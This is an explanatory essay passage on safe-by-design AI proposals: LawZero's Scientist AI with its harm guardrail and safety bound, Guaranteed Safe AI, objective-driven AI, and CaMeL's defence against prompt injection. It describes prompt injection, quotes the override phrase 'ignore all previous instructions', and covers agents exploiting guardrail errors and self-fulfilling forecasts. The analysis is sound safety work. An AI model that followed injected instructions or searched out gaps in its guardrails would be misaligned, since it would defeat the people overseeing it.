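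Spectre supports Grossman, since hardly anyone writing a memory-safe language before 2018 could have planned for it. But two of Grossman's examples also support the other side. Once people understood SQL injection and buffer overflows, the lasting fixes were parameterized queries and memory-safe languages, which block even variations nobody has thought of yet. Differential privacy goes further, because its guarantee covers every possible way of analysing the output. Designers learned from experience after release which property they needed, and could then build it in.

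Protective layers also work better on top of a sound design. For example, if a layer stopped 99 percent of attempts to exploit memory errors, C and C++ code with 1,000 flaws per million lines would still have 10 that attackers could use. That is 50 times Google's estimate for Rust with no extra layer. Vander Stoep adds that when flaws are plentiful, attackers can chain several together to get past the defences. Google still keeps the layers, and the CrabbyAVIF case supports that decision.

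Grossman's argument is stronger for AI, where people often cannot yet state the property they want. A compiler can enforce "never writes outside its own memory", but "never harms anyone" is too inexact to enforce that way. Even so, Grossman recommends finding the places where an AI can take actions or reach sensitive data, and constraining them "aggressively". Some of those constraints can be narrow design claims, such as that a program has no permission to delete a customer's files.

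## Safe-by-design proposals now on offer for AI

Some researchers want designs that rule out much broader harms than deleting a customer's files. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, has proposed one called Scientist AI. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, he launched the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025, with $40 million from philanthropists, to build an alternative to the leading companies' models.

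Scientist AI is meant to predict what is true without having any preference about what happens. This is close to the argument that a text predictor has no goals. But Bengio accepts the main objections to that argument, so LawZero wants to change both the text a model learns from and how it is trained.

### Marking who said what

LawZero would first sort its training text into two kinds of record. Direct measurements, outputs of executed code, and proven theorems become factual statements. Nearly everything else becomes a "communication act", a record that a named source said something at a certain time.

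*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of the Flat Earth Society, which says that the Earth constantly accelerates upward. The training data would correctly record that the society stated this in 2025, but leave open whether the claim is true. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical internet flooded with claims that the Earth is flat. An ordinary language model would learn to repeat the claim, while a model trained on marked text should only learn more about the people who make it.

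The marks also let a user ask whether X is true instead of what a person would say about X. Most text contains only claims, so the model would see few direct examples of the factual form. Training therefore has it evaluate "X is true" as a possible explanation whenever someone has written X.

For example, suppose the model gives a 20 percent probability to a drug lowering blood pressure. Researchers would report this 90 percent of the time if it were true and 30 percent of the time if it were false. After one such report, the probability should be

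(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 0.43.

The report counts as evidence, but the model doesn't have to believe it.

### Training towards the posterior

The central network, which LawZero calls the Predictor, takes a statement and returns a probability. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives an example in which the statement is that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and the Predictor returns 0.05.

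The correct answer, for training purposes, is the Bayesian posterior. This is the probability that follows from the training data Dₙ and a prior P₀, which assigns a probability to each possible explanation of the world before anyone looks at the data. For a statement y in context x, it is

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ).

The prior favours explanations with short descriptions. Training reduces a loss J(Q), which is zero only if the Predictor Q gives exactly the posterior's answer to every question. Nobody can compute this posterior exactly, so Q can only approximate it. Bengio and colleagues call Q "honest" if it reports this approximation regardless of the effect. An honest answer can still be wrong if the data are poor.

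Another network, the Explainer, proposes statements that might help answer a question, such as a sketch of a proof, and the Predictor estimates how probable each one is. Fornasiere and colleagues say the Explainer doesn't have to meet the same safety standard as the Predictor, because the Predictor is neutral and checks the Explainer's proposals.

### No reward for the effects of an answer

A predictor can be accurate by making its predictions come true, as when a pundit's forecast that a bank will fail helps cause the failure. A model could learn to do this if developers rewarded it for forecasts that turned out to be right after people had acted on them.

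Bengio and colleagues rule this out with a requirement they call consequence-invariance. Developers train the Predictor on a fixed set of data and may not reward it, or choose between versions of it, based on the effects of its answers. Later records of those effects can go into a future model's training data as ordinary observations.

The Predictor still has to be able to forecast its own effects. A published price forecast can move the market, for instance, so the surrounding software asks what the price would be if it published a forecast q. It then looks for a q that would still be right after publication:

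q = Q(y | x, do(publish q)).

There may be several such values or none, and the software has to choose by explicit rules that people can audit. In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues wrote that getting accurate answers to these hypothetical questions was an open problem.

The formal definition of consequence-invariance requires a symmetry in which swapping two futures that were equally likely beforehand makes no difference to how training treats a Predictor. The posterior has the same symmetry. In one of the paper's examples, a number moves left or right at each step, and the published forecast affects the odds. A Predictor with this symmetry can't steer the number towards 5 from both sides, because it would have to steer equally towards −5. But it can steer the number towards 0, which is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues point out this gap and add that the property is hard to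 test from a model's behaviour.

### Separate code for actions

The Predictor only produces probabilities. Separate software, the scaffold, runs searches, uses tools and decides whether to release an answer. Before releasing one, it asks the Predictor how likely a specified harm H would be with and without the release. It withholds the answer if

logit Q(H | release) − logit Q(H | withhold) ≥ α,

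where logit p = log(p / (1 − p)) and α is a limit that the designers choose.

In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55 percent chance that the steps would work and a 30 percent chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the scaffold returns "noprediction". If the chance of harm without the answer were 1 percent, the difference in the formula would be about 3.7.

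People have to define H, and the rule assumes that saying nothing is the safe choice. Bengio and colleagues say that cases where silence is risky need separate analysis.

### What the paper proves

Training never quite reaches the posterior, so it might produce a Predictor that consistently underestimates some harm. The paper's main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor. A Predictor is dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of H, calculated under the posterior, by more than a set limit compared with never answering.

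Bengio and colleagues divide all possible Predictors into bands with similar loss. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the network's weights are random. C is the most that training can multiply that share within a band. At every step of training,

P(the Predictor is dangerous) ≤ C × R.

If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. The bound holds because the dangerous share within each band is at most R before training, and training multiplies it by at most C. The overall chance is an average over the bands, so it can't exceed C times R.

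Bengio and colleagues call the theorem "algebraic" once the assumption about C is granted. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), from the nonprofit LawZero, describes the chance of a dangerous result as extremely small under clearly stated conditions. That small probability comes from separate, informal arguments that R and C are small, not from the theorem.

The argument about R is that serious harm would take many coordinated errors. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) compares this to winning at Go with random moves. If one move in 100 is good and a player needs 100 good moves, the chance of winning is 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰. The 2026 paper gives the example of a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that would have to misjudge 100 turns of conversation for each of 100 users for serious harm to occur. If 1 percent of Predictors make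 any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

That figure depends almost entirely on the assumption that errors are independent. A neural network applies what it has learned to many questions, so one flaw can cause thousands of similar errors. If one Predictor in a million underestimated emotional manipulation everywhere, R would be at least one in a million, however many conversations the harm required. LawZero relies on generalization to make the Predictor accurate, so it can't assume that errors won't generalize too.

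The paper states that the theorem doesn't assume independence and that the 1 percent figure is only illustrative. It also concedes that the rarity could disappear if harmful errors lie in directions where the loss hardly changes.

The argument about C is that training contains no signal pointing towards harm, so it could favour dangerous Predictors only by accident. This is a good reason to expect less trouble than from training that rewards results, but it doesn't quantify C. In practice, neither C nor R can be computed directly. Finding many dangerous Predictors in one band would show that R is large, but finding none wouldn't show that it is small. Sampling doesn't help much either, because almost no random network would have a loss as low as a trained one's.

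A simpler result in the paper's appendix does not need the assumption about C. With enough computation, the Predictor approaches the posterior, so it becomes as safe as the posterior would be behind the same guardrail. Safety still requires the guardrail to be adequate over a whole deployment. For example, if 1,000 answers each raised the log-odds of a disaster by 0.01, well below the limit for a single answer, and these effects simply added up, odds of one in a million would become about one in 45.

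### What the argument leaves out

The theorem covers only harm caused by misalignment in the Predictor itself. Bengio and colleagues exclude misuse by people, errors caused by too little data or computing power, and agents built on top of the Predictor. They also exclude attacks through hostile questions and deployments in which several Predictors interact.

The exclusion of honest mistakes matters because the theorem measures danger by the posterior, not by what actually happens. If nothing in the data suggests that a new chemical is toxic, an honest Predictor could approve it, and even if people died, the Predictor would not be dangerous by the theorem's definition.

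### Objections and LawZero's replies

One objection to Scientist AI is that good science needs action. When two things occur together, one may cause the other or something else may cause both, and an experiment is often the best way to find out which. Bengio and colleagues reply that the Predictor can learn from experiments people have recorded instead of doing its own, and that the scaffold can gather new evidence and pass it on. But they don't allow training the Predictor on the results of its own actions, since that would bring back the pressure they want to remove. Gwern's argument that agents learn better because they choose their own data therefore still applies, and Scientist AI might be less capable as a result.

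Bengio expects the opposite. In an interview recorded in April 2026, the podcast host Rob Wiblin doubted that Scientist AI could be more capable, because if it were, companies would be investing in it. Bengio answered that the mathematics was not yet public and that fierce competition keeps companies focused on small changes to their current methods.

Another objection is that the world wants agents, to which Bengio has two replies. The Predictor could soon act as a guardrail for other companies' agents, since blocking a harmful action only requires predicting the harm. LawZero also plans to later build an agent from the Predictor by asking it how likely each possible action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. 80,000 Hours quotes Bengio as saying that the same kind of mathematics can provide guarantees for such an agent.

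The 2026 paper doesn't contain those guarantees, and an agent makes them harder to give. An agent searches many actions for one that scores well, so it may find one that the Predictor has scored wrongly. Suppose the Predictor wrongly approves one harmful action in 10,000. If the errors are independent, an agent that considers 10,000 harmful actions has a 63 percent chance of finding at least one that the Predictor approves. Bengio has said LawZero will need to design agents that don't exploit weaknesses in the guardrail. LawZero describes agents as a current direction of its research.

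Wiblin also reports that critics worry Scientist AI will arrive too late, because the leading models are advancing quickly and are expensive to match. LawZero would need billions of dollars to train a model of that size from scratch. Bengio replies that it can reuse most of the data and techniques behind today's models. He also says the stakes are high enough to justify trying the approach without a guarantee that it will work, which is a sound reason to fund the research but doesn't address the worry about timing.

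Retraining an existing language model would be the easiest shortcut, but the safety argument doesn't cover it, because such a model has already learned from unmarked text. Bengio and colleagues say the Predictor should not start this way, although experiments with retrained models could still provide useful evidence.

Bengio said in 2025 that the hardest part might be fixing the meaning of the statements that the model uses as explanations. "X is true" might come to mean something else, perhaps "a careful expert would say X". The statements might also leave out some of the model's knowledge. Bengio thinks a guardrail can tolerate some omissions, because it can block an action whenever the Predictor's output is uncertain.

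### The evidence for Scientist AI so far

The 2026 paper reports no experiments with a trained Predictor. It lists requirements for the program that marks the text but gives no finished algorithm. It cites a 2022 method for learning causal structure as an early implementation of the training target. It also proposes tests, such as checking whether the Predictor gives consistent answers to paraphrases, translations and contradictions, and whether it distinguishes "X is true" from "someone said X".

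Scientist AI clearly has one of the marks of a durable claim, a very thorough written list of assumptions. It is weaker on independent enforcement, because the same network produces the answers and estimates their harm, so one flaw could affect both. The trusted base includes that network and the program that marks the text. A dangerous Predictor might look like a slightly inaccurate one, so its failures would be hard to see. Hostile testing can't begin until a full system exists.

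The argument depends most on the exclusion premise, particularly the assumption that dangerous Predictors are rare at every level of loss. Nobody has shown that this assumption is false, but the case for it relies on intuitions about very large spaces, which are easy to get wrong.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Bengio, proposes proving that an action is not harmful, whereas Scientist AI would estimate whether it is. The framework has three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world; a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The proof can also concern a probability, for example that the chance of a violation is below one in a million.

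For an AI that manages a power grid, the world model could describe how cables heat up, and the specification could set a maximum temperature. Software would reject any plan that lacked a valid proof. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency put £59 million into a programme based on this idea, with Dalrymple in charge.

Andrew Dickson, a critic, argued in 2024 that safety proofs are about a model of the world and can't guarantee much about the world. Engineers understand cables well, but nobody has a model of the human body that could prove a new molecule harmless. Supporters answer that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and the AI can reject any plan that can't be shown to be safe. That works if the model's authors know roughly where their knowledge is incomplete. It also makes the AI less useful wherever knowledge is poor.

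The framework does well on two criteria, since a proof checker can be small and doesn't have to rely on the AI that wrote the proof. The safety argument depends most on the environment premise, that the world behaves as modeled, and almost as much on the coverage premise, because someone has to write the specification. Neither premise is hopeless, but both are far easier to defend for a power grid than for a general assistant that advises millions of people.

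### Objective-driven AI

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio, wants to put the guardrails inside the planner. In a design LeCun published in 2022, an AI uses a learned world model to predict the results of possible actions, then chooses the actions with the lowest cost. In simplified form, it picks

a* = the plan a that minimizes T(s(a)) + G(s(a)),

where s(a) is the predicted result, T measures how far it falls short of the task, and G is a penalty for breaking a guardrail. LeCun argues that such a system is safe by construction, because it can do nothing except pursue its objectives within its guardrails. A language model has no comparable step at which it must check a plan before producing it.

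G can miss a danger because it applies to the predicted result. A kitchen robot might have a guardrail against moving a knife towards a person. If its cameras miss a child behind the counter, a plan that moves the knife towards the child gets a low penalty and the robot carries it out. Searching for the plan with the lowest penalty can make this worse, because a plan may get a low penalty precisely where the world model is wrong. Robotics researchers know this problem well and have ways to reduce it, such as penalizing plans when the model is uncertain.

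The claim therefore depends most on the exclusion premise, because both the world model and the penalty must be accurate for every plan the system might choose. In 2025 Meta reported that robot arms planning with its V-JEPA 2 world model picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in new surroundings 65 to 80 percent of the time, but this tested skill rather than guardrails. LeCun left Meta late that year to start Advanced Machine Intelligence, a company that works on world models.

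The design separates the guardrails from the task, which makes them easier to inspect and test. But until someone specifies the exact guardrails, outsiders can't tell what failure would count against the claim that the design is "safe by construction".

### CaMeL and prompt injection

CaMeL makes a much narrower claim. It protects agents from prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions contained in text it reads, such as an email or a web page. This can happen because a language model receives the user's request and the text as one sequence of tokens, without the separation that parameterized queries give a database.

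In 2025, Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich presented CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested, and says the details are in the meeting notes. One model sees only this request and writes a short program to open the notes, find the document's name and Bob's address, and send the document. Ordinary software runs the program, and a second model, which can't use any tools, reads the notes and extracts those details.

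Text in the notes therefore can't add a step to the program. The notes might still supply a false address for Bob. To guard against this, the software labels each piece of data with where it came from and who may see it. Before each action, it checks these labels against written policies, and it can refuse to send a confidential file to an address that came from an untrusted source.

The researchers tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. In the revised version of the paper, it completed 77 percent of the tasks with its security guarantee, compared with 84 percent for an undefended system, and used nearly three times as many tokens. The design can't handle some tasks. For example, if a user says "do what this email asks", the first model can't write the program because it isn't allowed to read the email.

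Debenedetti and colleagues list other limits. Someone has to write the policies, and users who get too many approval requests may start accepting them without reading. An attacker can still put false statements in a document to mislead someone who reads its summary. Side channels also remain, because the number of times a program repeats an action can reveal a private value.

CaMeL has more of the marks than the other proposals. Its property is fairly exact, its limits are written down, and ordinary software enforces the rules whatever the second model outputs. LawZero also expects its marked text to weaken prompt injection, because the Predictor would treat "ignore all previous instructions" as something that someone wrote. But that protection would depend on what a network had learned rather than, as in CaMeL, on a program that people can read.

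CaMeL depends most on the coverage premise, because an attacker may be able to do harm without adding a step or breaking a policy. In January 2026, researchers including two of CaMeL's creators extended the approach to agents that operate a computer through its screen. Their version kept up to 57 percent of the performance of leading models and stopped injected text from adding instructions. However, an attacker could alter what appeared on the screen so that the agent took the wrong branch of its approved plan.
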